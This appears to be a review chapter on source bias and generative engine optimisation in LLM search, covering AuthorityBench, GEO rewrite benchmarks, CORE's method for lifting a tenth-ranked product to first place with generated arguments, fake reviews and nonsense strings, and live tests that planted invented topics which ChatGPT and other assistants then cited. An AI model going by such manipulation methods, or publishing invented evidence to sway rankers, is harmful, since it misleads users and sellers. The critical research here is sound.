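The prestige of the cited journal had no systematic effect in AuthorityBench. Khurana and colleagues sorted the fabricated citations into four tiers of prestige. Error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between tiers for any model and did not rise or fall steadily with prestige. The form of the citation mattered more. Opening with "According to" and a source was among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the safest for six.

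### Relevance against references

An influential experiment in early 2024 suggested that models paid too little attention to signs of authority. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and real web pages arguing for each answer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and asked it to answer the question. They tested each paragraph against at least five opposing paragraphs, in both orders, and defined its win rate as the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supported.

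The researchers then edited the paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the text in a more objective tone, either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised it substantially. One of these edits only added an opening sentence saying that the text was about the question, which it quoted word for word. This too is a presentation effect, because the sentence adds no evidence for either answer.

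Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features that people use to judge credibility. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also found relevant text more persuasive across most model sizes. However, it used a much looser test, counting a text as relevant if it named the thing in question. A text that is irrelevant by that standard gives the model almost nothing to use, so the finding supports only part of Wan and colleagues' conclusion.

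The original experiment also has limits. It tested models from 2023, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, allowed only yes or no answers, and edited only paragraphs arguing for "yes". *MillStone* (2025) objects that the prompts were not neutral and may have biased the responses. The researchers also told the models to use only the information in the text, and left out each page's address and date. The models were therefore not told who had published each page, and a reference within the paragraph was one of the few signs of authority available to them.

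Later studies that name the publisher find a strong effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or product, so the models could not use training or common sense to tell which was right. They measured how far the probability of an answer moved when they attributed the tables to invented sources. All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven preferred tables from government agencies or newspapers to tables from named individuals or social media users.

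All the models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the models' preference, although a second copy adds no independent evidence. Because posting the same claim twice takes little effort, repetition is another cue that deserves far less weight than these models gave it.

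These results are compatible with those of Wan and colleagues because they come from a different kind of choice. When two texts are equally relevant and plausible and differ only in their source, even a small preference for one source can decide the answer. Real web pages differ in how directly they address the question, and that difference can outweigh a reference.

What a model says it finds credible is a poor guide to what it chooses. Wan and colleagues found little relation between a paragraph's win rate and the model's rating of how convincing it was. Schuster and colleagues made 195 comparisons of stated and actual preferences. In 38 of them, the model significantly preferred one kind of source when asked directly and the opposite kind when it had to resolve a conflict.

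### Source names in live search

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a source's name can outweigh merit in current systems. The researchers had twelve agents, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, accommodation and research papers. A model that could not see the source checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating each list so that every item appeared in every position.

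Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others, and the agents largely agreed on which ones. All twelve favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

The researchers next looked at pairs in which one item met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents chose the worse item 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks). With the sites reversed, they chose it 2% of the time. When neither site was clearly preferred or avoided, the figure was 19%.

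Part of this contrast follows from the method, because a site counts as preferred when agents in the same runs select its items more often. Items from a preferred site could also be better in ways that the list of requirements missed. Song and colleagues therefore kept the titles and content fixed and changed only the source label. In every model and task, the same items did better with a preferred site's name than with an avoided site's. Hiding the names and addresses weakened the preferences.

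A site's reputation can be a reasonable guide to its delivery, its returns and the accuracy of its listings, which a short search result doesn't show. Song and colleagues propose that agents fill in this missing information with preconceptions about the source. When the researchers supplied the information, the agents relied less on the source. If a little-known shop states its return policy and the dimensions of its lamp, an agent therefore has less to guess from the shop's name.

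## Rewriting text that the model already has in front of it

A lamp seller can have a language model rewrite a whole page, adding detail, quoting an expert and tidying the layout at the same time. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) began with experiments on which rewrites help. Most of these experiments skip retrieval. The researchers put a rewritten page into the model's prompt beside a fixed set of competing pages and measure how the answer changes. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) notes that three GEO benchmarks work this way. Because only one page changes, the design can show that the rewrite caused the difference, but only for pages that a search has already found.

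### Nine ways to rewrite a web page

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *GEO*. They collected 10,000 queries, each with the text of the top five Google results, and set aside 1,000 for testing. For each test query, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it in nine ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the query from the five pages, citing them in its answer.

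An answer in prose has no first or second place, so the researchers needed another way to measure how prominent a page was. Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, credits a page with the words in every sentence that cites it and gives earlier sentences more weight:

score(i) = Σ [ |s| × exp(−pos(s)/n) ] / total words in the answer

The sum runs over the sentences s that cite page i. |s| is the number of words in the sentence, and pos(s) is its place among the answer's n sentences. If a sentence cites several pages, each gets an equal share of its words. The scores of all five pages are then scaled to add up to 100%.

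Suppose an answer about lamps has four sentences of equal length, each citing a different page. The weights are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, so the four pages get 35%, 27%, 21% and 17% after scaling, and the uncited fifth page gets nothing. Moving the last sentence to the front would roughly double its page's share, although the answer would use no more of that page's text. Aggarwal and colleagues assume that readers pay most attention to the start of an answer. They base this on click rates in ordinary search, not on a study of people reading AI answers.

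*AgenticGEO* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) repeated the nine rewrites with two newer open models. The table gives the selected page's average share (%) of the answer in both studies.

| Rewrite | GPT-3.5 Turbo (original study) | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 23.8 | 21.6 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 22.3 | 21.1 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
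| Cite sources | 24.6 | 22.5 | 22.0 |
| Add technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| Sound authoritative | 21.3 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | 20.7 | 20.0 |

### What "up to 40%" means

In the original study, adding quotations raised a page's share from 19.3% to 27.2%. This gain of 7.9 percentage points, a 41% relative increase, is the main source of the claim that GEO can boost visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez observes that people often repeat the figure as a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

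The experiment didn't measure traffic or retrieval, since it involved no clicks and Google had already found all five pages. A page's share also differs from its probability of being cited, because a page can gain share by supplying two sentences instead of one in the same answers. The five shares always add up to 100%, so the 7.9-point gain came from the other four pages.

Aggarwal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on seven aspects, including its relevance and how likely a user was to click on it. They rescaled the ratings so that the baseline was again 19.3. Adding quotations again helped most, but it raised the score only to 24.7, a gain of 28%.

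With the newer models, the gains from changes of style almost disappeared. Improving fluency had added 5.4 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only about half a point with Qwen and less with Llama. Simplifying the language reduced the page's share slightly with both. Adding quotations, statistics or sources still added between 1.9 and 3.6 points. The answering models may explain only part of the change, since the two teams probably also used different models to write the new versions.

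Any gain from fluency alone is a presentation effect, but a new quotation gives the model more material to use, and the page's extra share of the answer may reflect that. This would also explain how adding references could help here when Wan and colleagues found that references did not make a paragraph more convincing, because a page can supply more of an answer's text without changing the answer's conclusion.

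Two of the study's examples show that the added material needs checking. In a page about Swiss chocolate, the rewrite attributed a consumption figure to a survey by a named research group, and the page's share rose by 132%. In a page about robots in the workforce, it inserted a "staggering" 70% increase in robotic involvement over the past decade, and the share rose by 66%. The survey and the growth rate are factual claims, although Aggarwal and colleagues describe such edits as adding no substantial new information. Martinez notes that the method places no strong constraint on whether such claims are true. A seller who asks a model to "add statistics" could therefore unintentionally publish invented evidence.

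The benefit also depended on the page's rank in the search results. When the researchers rewrote all five pages to cite sources, the fifth result's share rose by 115% and the first result's fell by 30%. Adding quotations and statistics produced a similar pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that GEO could help small publishers, who often rank low. But the fifth page probably started with a much smaller share than the first, so the percentages make the shift look larger than it was.

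A further test used Perplexity, a public AI search service. Adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9%. According to Martinez, the test covered 200 examples, and the researchers uploaded the pages as files. A commercial system therefore responded to the rewrites, but it did not have to find the pages itself.

*C-SEO Bench* (2025), by contrast, found most rewriting methods largely ineffective when it tested them across several tasks and subject areas. Traditional search optimisation, which tries to move a page higher in the list the model receives, worked significantly better. This fits the evidence that models often favour early positions.

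Martinez argues that this does not refute the original study, because the two measured different outcomes. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes C-SEO Bench's measure as citation rank. Suppose a lamp guide adds a useful quotation and the model now cites it for two sentences instead of one, but still after two other guides. Its share of the answer rises but its citation rank stays the same, so the change does not help a publisher who wants to be the first source named.

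### Changing one feature at a time

Rewriting a page for fluency can change every sentence, so you can't tell from the result which change the model responded to. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tested 18 features separately in *What Gets Cited*. All three authors work for the software company Sprinklr, which has piloted an optimisation checklist based on the results.

The researchers began with 100 product reviews that GPT-4o had compiled using web search, and replaced the brands and publishers with invented names. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote 80 pairs of reviews meant to differ only in that feature. For example, one review might state a price and the other leave it out, while the remaining facts were the same and the lengths were within 5% of each other. Each model received a pair as its only search results and was told to answer only from them and cite their URLs. The researchers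 recorded which review it cited first.

They phrased each question in three ways, put the reviews in both orders and ran every combination five times, for 2,400 trials per feature on each model. The test of position needed only 1,200 because order was the feature under study. In total, they ran 42,000 trials per model, or 252,000 across the six models.

To separate the effect of a feature from that of order, the researchers fitted a regression for each feature and model:

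logit Pr(A cited first) = β₀ + β₁x + u + v

A is the version the researchers expected to win, and x is +0.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The terms u and v allow for differences between pairs and between the two orders of the same pair. The value exp(β₀), which the paper reports as an odds ratio, is the odds that the model cites A first, with order balanced out, so 1 means 50%, 3 means 75% and 36 means 97%. The table gives a selection of the results.

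| Version A against version B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic / off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 221 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| Listed first / second | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 2,002 | 1,795 | >10,000 |
| Price / no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 36.1 | 7.82 | 6.26 | 30.4 |
| Dated 2026 / dated 2019 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 68.7 | 14.4 | 1,494 | >10,000 |
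| Specifications / none | 8.63 | >10,000 | 238 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 243 |
| Confident / hedged wording | 599 | 754 | 10.6 | 2.67 | 5.44 | 4.75 |
| Neutral / promotional tone | 1.45 | 362 | 2.02 | 1.31 | 1.81 | 2.08 |
| Organised sections / dense paragraphs | 1.68 | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.25 |

In Vishwakarma and colleagues' table, only relevance and position have odds ratios above 100 in all six models. Price falls short in four models and date in two, although the researchers call all four factors "gatekeepers" and say that they pass 100 in every model. Every model still favoured the review with a price and the one with the recent date.

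Formatting had little effect, and organised sections raised the odds in some models but lowered them in others. By contrast, the judges in Soumik's study often strongly preferred answers in markdown. This difference may arise because a model writing its own answer only needs to find the facts in its sources, whereas a judge compares two finished answers.

### Odds ratios too large to interpret

Odds ratios above 10,000 are imprecise. If version A wins every trial, raising the estimated odds always improves the regression's fit, so no finite estimate is best and the software stops at an arbitrary large number. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore advise treating such values as decisive wins, without comparing their sizes.

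Even "decisive" may be too strong. The regression estimates the odds for a typical pair, but pairs can differ greatly. If a model nearly always cites A first in most pairs and nearly always cites B first in the rest, the odds for a typical pair can be enormous even though A loses a substantial share of trials. For example, if the typical odds are 10,000 to 1 (log-odds of 9.2) and the log-odds vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 10, A wins only about 82% of trials. The percentage of trials won would be easier to interpret.

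The fitting software also gave warnings for 17 of the 108 estimates. One was Claude's estimate of 362 for neutral over promotional text, where no other model's estimate exceeded 2.08.

The results for dates are another reason for caution. The researchers also compared each dated review with an undated one. For Gemini, the odds ratio was 1.99 for a 2026 date against no date, and 2.32 for no date against 2019. If each date had a fixed value, the odds ratio for 2026 against 2019 would be the product of these, about 4.6, but the reported figure is above 10,000. In every model, the direct comparison gives an odds ratio at least nine times the product. Seeing two dates may prompt a model to compare them, so that an old date hurts a review much more beside a recent one than beside an undated one. The estimates may also be unstable.

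The design made large effects likely because the reviews in each pair were closely matched and 86% of answers contained only one address. A recent date would usually have less influence among real pages than it did here.

For a seller, the safest lesson is to state the price and specifications, which a buyer would want anyway. Anyone can change a date without touching the rest of the page, but putting "2026" on a review last revised in 2019 gives the model false information about how current the review is. Wording can also mislead, since replacing "may last ten years" with "lasts ten years" makes a stronger claim.

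### Rewriting by trial and error

The experiments so far tested people's guesses about which edits would improve an item's ranking. An automated optimiser can instead look for successful edits by trial and error. It proposes an edit, submits the new text to the ranker along with the competing items, and checks where its item ranks. If the item ranks higher, the optimiser keeps the edit and tries to improve on it. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it must query the ranker, often many times.

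In ACES, their mock shop, Allouah and colleagues tested a seller agent that revises a product description only once. They first recorded what a shopping agent bought in 200 trials with the eight products in shuffled positions. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. The seller agent, a second model such as GPT-4.1, received the page, the product's features and every product's share of sales, and rewrote the description. They instructed it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. They then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles, so that only the description had changed.

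The rewritten product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 75% of the combinations of product category and shopping agent, however, there was no statistically significant change. With eight categories and three agents, that leaves six successes:

| Shopping agent | Significant gains, in percentage points |
|---|---|
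| Claude Sonnet 4 | Toilet paper +15.4, phone cover +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Mousepad +21.8, office lamp +16.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Phone cover +23.6, toothpaste +9.0 |

If the averages give each category equal weight, the other six categories gained about one point each with GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and lost about half a point with Claude. A seller who pays for such a rewrite could therefore see a large gain, but probably won't. The phone cover gained with two of the agents, but no other product gained significantly with more than one, so a description that works with one agent may not work with another.

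Some of these gains may also come from added facts rather than presentation, because the seller agent could draw on the product's feature list. It also had data on how often the shopping agent chose each competitor, which real sellers usually lack.

### Learning rules that work on many pages

Running a separate search for every page takes a lot of computation, so several systems are designed to learn instructions that will improve new pages.

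Bagga, Farias and Korkotashvili (2025), in *E-GEO*, tested 15 instructions for rewriting product listings, using seven models to rewrite the listings and five to rank the products. They then repeatedly revised the instructions according to how well the rewritten listings ranked. The optimised instructions did significantly better than the originals. Revisions that began from different instructions also converged on a similar pattern, which suggests that some advice works for many products.

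Bagga and colleagues report that the gains reflected real improvements in content when the ranker's prompt included a simple defence against manipulation. That conclusion is specific to their setting, and a ranker without the defence might also reward text that is merely persuasive.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) presents AutoGEO, which has a language model explain why the search system prefers some pages to others, then condenses the explanations into rules for a rewriting model. The evaluation also scores how useful the search system's answers are, since a rewrite could help the page's publisher while making the answer worse for the reader.

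Yuan and colleagues designed AgenticGEO because the best rewrite varies from page to page. For nearly half of the pages they examined, none of the nine original methods succeeded. Their system keeps an archive of rewriting strategies, each specifying a goal, constraints, reasoning steps, a format and a tone. During training, it alters these parts to make new strategies and tests some of them on the search model. It keeps a new strategy if that strategy beats others of its kind or differs enough from those already in the archive. This variety prevents the system from settling on one style that suits only some pages.

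To limit queries, AgenticGEO trains a small model, called the critic, to predict how much a strategy will help a particular page. The critic screens new strategies, and AgenticGEO tests only the most promising ones and a few random others on the real search model. With 700 of these tests, about 41% of the full number, the system achieved 98% of its best score. Needing fewer tests matters because a publisher can query a public assistant only so often. When AgenticGEO later rewrites a page, the critic chooses up to three strategies to apply in turn.

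Yuan and colleagues compared the systems on three sets of pages. The table gives the rewritten page's percentage share of the answer for the two search models.

| Pages and search model | No rewrite | Add quotations | AutoGEO | AgenticGEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google results, Qwen2.5 32B | 20.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Google results, Llama 3.3 70B | 19.2 | 21.6 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| Short Bing passages, Qwen2.5 32B | 20.1 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
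| Short Bing passages, Llama 3.3 70B | 19.7 | 25.7 | 30.0 | 33.5 |
| Amazon products, Qwen2.5 32B | 18.0 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 26.6 |
| Amazon products, Llama 3.3 70B | 19.7 | 20.7 | 21.5 | 26.9 |

AgenticGEO did best throughout, but its designers ran the tests. AutoGEO was often little better than the simple instruction to add quotations, and with Qwen it was slightly worse on two of the three sets. Automated methods don't always beat a good fixed rule.

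The gains were largest for the short passages from Bing. This may be because the score rises with the amount of text an answer takes from a source, and a short passage has the most room for added text. The results don't separate this from the effect of better writing.

Yuan and colleagues also checked how far each rewrite departed from the original meaning. They used BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words. AutoGEO's rewrites departed noticeably further than AgenticGEO's. But a rewrite can score high for similarity and still be inaccurate. Changing a lamp's "two-year guarantee" to a "five-year guarantee" would leave almost every word the same but put a false promise on the page.

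### Lifting the last product to first place

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report the most dramatic figures in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. Their method, CORE, tries to move the last of ten products to the top of a model's recommendations. They searched Amazon for 200 products in each of 15 categories and saved the ten results from each search. They tested CORE on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

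Without any added text, the tenth product never reached even the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. Jin and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

log Pr(item ranked first) = content score − λ × position + constant

Here λ is the penalty for each place further down the list. The tenth item has to raise its content score by 9λ to score as high overall as an equally good first item. CORE tries to do this by adding text to the product's description.

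The main version of CORE closely follows the trial-and-error loop. A language model receives the shopper's query, all ten products and the target, and drafts an argument for ranking the target highly. CORE adds the draft to the target's description and has the search model rank the products again. If the new ranking is too far from the desired order, another model revises the draft and the cycle repeats. The text is either a step-by-step comparison with the other products or a short customer review, and it isn't prompt injection because it contains no commands.

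With the better form for each model, the target reached the top five in 91.4% of cases and first place in 80.3%. Using a different model to revise the drafts reduced success only moderately. For household products ranked by GPT-4o, the comparison text put the target first 81% of the time when GPT-4o also revised it, and 74% to 77% when another model did. A promoter therefore doesn't need to write with the model that ranks the product, but does need to see that model's rankings.

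Another version of CORE uses a small open model to search for character strings that raise the product's rank. The strings look like nonsense, and they put household products first only about a third of the time. Human readers flagged them as manipulated 98.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the comparison text and 18.4% for the reviews. The readers also flagged 12% of ordinary descriptions, so they could barely distinguish the reviews from normal text.

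The 80% figure should not be treated as a result about better product descriptions, mainly because of those reviews. The writing model was told to sound like a customer who had bought the product and compared it with others, but there was no such customer. A seller who published the text would be inventing evidence. The comparison text worked about as well without claiming a purchase, so that false claim isn't essential. But its writer had to argue for the target product regardless of the facts, and the target didn't have to suit the shopper. The experiment therefore can't show how much an honest seller could help a product by rewriting its text.

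The fixed list is another limitation. CORE's writer could see all nine competitors, and the search model received the same ten products in every round. On a live marketplace, the list would change as shoppers changed their wording and rivals changed their prices, and an argument tailored to one list might fail on another. The target was also certain to be on the list, whereas an assistant that reads only the top five results would miss a product ranked tenth.

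### Comparing one method with another

CORE's 80%, AgenticGEO's rise from about 20% to 25% and the ACES seller's average gain of three to six points measure different things. CORE counts how often a product that started last ends up first. AgenticGEO measures a page's share of an answer that may draw on several pages. ACES measures the change from a product's existing share of sales when the agent can buy only one product.

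Wen and colleagues also point out that methods differ in what they are allowed to change, which makes results hard to compare even when two studies use the same measure. One method may be limited to appending a short text, while another can rewrite the whole page. By their classification, AutoGEO can add and delete information, whereas AgenticGEO mainly rephrases and restructures existing text. A method with more freedom may therefore score higher without having a better search procedure.

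They propose that benchmarks state which part of a page a method may edit, what kind of edit it may make and what must stay intact. A fair test of two optimisers would give both the same pages, permitted edits and budget, and would report how often each broke the rules. For a lamp description, one rule could be that every price, measurement and guarantee in the new version must match the original.

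## Whether rewriting still works after retrieval, under competition and in public assistants

The CORE, AgenticGEO and original GEO experiments guaranteed each rewritten page a place in the prompt. In a public assistant, a rewrite can make the page harder to find. Martinez's identity gives the net effect by multiplying the chances of search, retrieval and citation. The table shows the calculation for an illustrative case.

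| | Original page | Rewritten page |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant searches the web | 42% | 42% |
| Search retrieves the page | 30% | 20% |
| Model cites the page once retrieved | 20% | 28% |
| Page appears in an answer | 2.52% | 2.35% |

The search rate comes from measurements by Schulte and colleagues, which Martinez reports. ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of their runs, which covered a small set of Swiss queries. The other inputs are invented. The rewrite raises the chance of citation after retrieval by a relative 40%, about the size of the best-known GEO gain, yet the page appears in slightly fewer answers. It would have appeared in as many answers as before if the retrieval rate had fallen only to 21.4%.

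The search rate is the same for both versions, so it doesn't affect which one wins, but it limits what any rewrite can achieve. A page that the assistant retrieved and cited every time it searched would still appear in only 42% of answers. The limit also depends on how people phrase their requests. Xu and colleagues, whose audit Martinez reviews, found that Google showed an AI-written overview for 13.7% of trending queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

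A seller who pastes each version into a prompt would see 20% for the original and 28% for the rewrite, and conclude that the rewrite worked. A seller who tracks a live assistant but discards answers written without a search would see 6% and 5.6%. Martinez recommends keeping answers in the data even when they involve no search or citation, because they are also outcomes.

### When the page has to be found again

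In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured these losses in a complete search system with 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries. A retriever selects 100 passages by matching words, a reranker reorders them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each query, the researchers picked a random page from the top ten. A model rewrote the page without seeing the query, and the researchers then put the new version in the index and reran the search.

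They tested ten rewriting methods from earlier GEO research. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the chosen page reached each stage.

| Rewrite | Top 20 at retrieval | Top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 100 | 50 |
| Body text: improve fluency | 57 | 91 | 50 |
| Body text: add statistics | 57 | 90 | 48 |
| Body text: add quotations | 57 | 90 | 47 |
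| Body text: add technical terms | 50 | 80 | 47 |
| Body text: AutoGEO | 37 | 58 | 39 |
| Body text: average of ten methods | 53 | 84 | 47 |
| Titles, headings and other fields: average | 71 | 83 | 52 |
| Body text and fields together: average | 67 | 75 | 48 |

On average, rewriting the body text cut retrieval by 9%, reranking by 16% and citation by 6%. None of the ten methods raised the final citation rate. The reranking figure exaggerates the harm, because the researchers chose only pages that were already in the top ten, so the baseline was 100% and no edit could raise it. A control edit that changed nothing important would have shown how much of the loss comes from this selection, but the experiment didn't include one.

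The averages also imply that the rewrites may have worked as intended on pages that stayed in the top ten. GPT-5-mini cited half of the original pages. After rewriting, 84% of pages remained in the top ten, and the model cited 47% of all pages, or about 56% of those that remained. With AutoGEO, it cited 67% of the remaining pages, but 42% had dropped out. Part of the increase may be due to selection, since pages near the bottom of the top ten were probably the most likely to drop out and the least likely to be cited.

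Much of the loss at retrieval came from changes in vocabulary. One rewrite replaced "sleeping" with "somnolence", a word few people would search for. AutoGEO also made pages much longer, which diluted the words that matched the query. When Kim and colleagues switched to a retriever that compares meanings instead of words, AutoGEO's loss at retrieval shrank from 36% to 2%, and the average loss from 9% to 2%. They take this to confirm that rewriting body text is unreliable with any retriever, but it also suggests that large losses depend on word matching.

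Rewriting only the title, headings, search summary and machine-readable data had the opposite effect at retrieval, raising the top-20 rate from 58% to 71%. These fields are short and full of words that searchers use. But they contributed little to the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for the exact passage behind each citation, most passages came from the body text.

Kim and colleagues then designed a method that puts key names and numbers in the fields, opens the body with the main claim and leaves good text unchanged. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%, even though a fifth of the pages still fell out of the top ten.

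The results are least encouraging for sellers, because shopping was the only one of nine subject areas in which all ten methods reduced citations. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because product pages are already well organised and more formal text doesn't suit shoppers' casual requests, such as "gift ideas for my friend". AgenticGEO had improved Amazon listings by seven to nine percentage points when their place in the prompt was guaranteed. A lamp seller who tries such a rewrite should at least keep plain terms like "desk lamp" in the title and text.

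### When competitors rewrite too

Most GEO experiments rewrite one page and leave competing pages unchanged. Suppose five equally good lamp guides share an answer in proportion to their weights, and a rewrite multiplies a guide's weight by 1.5.

| Guides that adopt the rewrite | Share of each adopter | Share of each other guide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
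| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | – |

The first publisher to rewrite its guide gains 7.3 points, but once all five have done so, each guide's share is back at 20%. The last publisher to hold out still has a reason to rewrite, because doing so raises its guide's share from 14.3% to 20%. All five may therefore end up paying for rewrites without gaining any share.

*C-SEO Bench* found few significant gains even for single pages. It also varied how many competitors used a method, and Martinez reports that the gains shrank as more of them did, with the competition approaching a zero-sum game. Few other experiments vary adoption, and Martinez proposes testing every method with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the documents rewritten.

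Theoretical work has gone further than experiments here. Hu (2025) models publishers' choice of whether to attack a search system as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and studies when they would cooperate instead. Martinez describes a 2026 model of competing content creators in which citations and payment from the AI system can sustain investment in content. Both conclusions depend on the models' assumptions.

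Readers can benefit from universal adoption even if publishers do not. If all five guides make the same change, their shares stay the same, but adding verified prices makes the answer more useful, while adding confident wording or invented statistics makes it worse.

### Filling a gap in the web

Tests on public assistants have produced more striking results than these benchmarks, but many of those tests exploit gaps in the web's information rather than a presentation bias. If only one page covers a subject, an assistant that searches for it has little else to use, however the page is written. A page exploits a presentation bias only when it beats comparable pages because of its wording or placement.

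The best-known test used a topic that was easy to dominate because almost nobody searches for it, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The page cited a recent contest in South Dakota, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. ChatGPT and Google's AI then presented him as the champion, according to his report, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*.

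Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested information gaps and presentation together. They invented 56 topics, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones" (offices where tracking is switched off), and published one page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. In 31% of the 504 answers, the assistant cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source.

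Success depended heavily on where the page was hosted. The success rate was 56% for pages on an established website more than six years old, 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, and zero for pages on new sites they had not submitted. A sceptical tone made little difference to whether the page appeared. It made warnings more likely, but across all tones, 73% of the answers that used or cited a page expressed no doubt.

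GEO features had no detectable effect. The researchers gave 46 pages statistics, citations, technical terms, an early summary and safety guidance, and removed all five from the other ten. Their reported odds ratio of 0.91 compares pages with the features to the midpoint between the two groups. Comparing the two groups directly gives an odds ratio of 0.82 (95% confidence interval about 0.49 to 1.38). The features could have helped a little or done some harm, but they probably didn't double the odds of success.

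This doesn't show that presentation is unimportant in a crowded market. A page with no rivals has no close contest for wording to decide.

Guerra and colleagues had chosen the five features by comparing pages that ChatGPT retrieved or cited with pages that it did not. Pages with accurate technical terms had 2.26 times the odds of being retrieved, whereas adding technical terms in SAGEO Arena lowered retrieval. The first result is a correlation. Pages that already use technical terms well may match difficult questions better, and inserting the terms into another page would not give it that advantage.

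### A made-up concept and a made-up deodorant

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger live test, which shows how quickly success falls when more has already been written about a topic. They recorded which websites ten AI search platforms cited, then posted articles on nine of those sites that accept posts from ordinary users. The articles covered a made-up concept, which Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* identifies as the "Cactus Gravity Protocol"; an opinion on whether AI will replace junior programmers; and a made-up keyboard. The researchers asked every platform five questions about each topic daily for a week.

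| Topic | Platforms that cited a post | All answers that cited a post | Answers citing a post, after a platform's first citation | Answers repeating a planted detail, after the first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 of 10 | about 39% | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 19% | 4% |
| Made-up keyboard | 3 of 10 | about 9% | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns leave out platforms that never cited a post and the days before a platform first cited one, which makes the method look more reliable than it was. The column for all answers assumes that the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the topics. DeepSeek cited no posts on any topic. ChatGPT cited posts about the concept in 7 of 20 answers once it had started citing them, but cited none on the other two topics. Perplexity cited posts about the concept in 13 of 35 answers without repeating any of the planted details.

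In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, nine led to at least one citation or repeated detail, and one led to neither. Liu and colleagues do not attribute the differences between their three main topics to competition alone, because the kind of question also changed. The keyboard had also never appeared on the web before, but questions about which keyboard to buy let real products compete with it.

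The choice of website again mattered. For five little-known places, the researchers posted matching articles on a site that the platforms often cited and on one that they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first signal every time. Among the rarely cited sites, the most successful needed 20 posts before any platform picked it up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site earned no citations within a week. All the articles followed one template with statistics, quotations or links, so the experiment compares websites rather than writing styles.

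Vendors also sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to promote an invented research topic, and it published 13 posts within 28 minutes. ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts within an hour. This was a single purchase on another topic with no existing content, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

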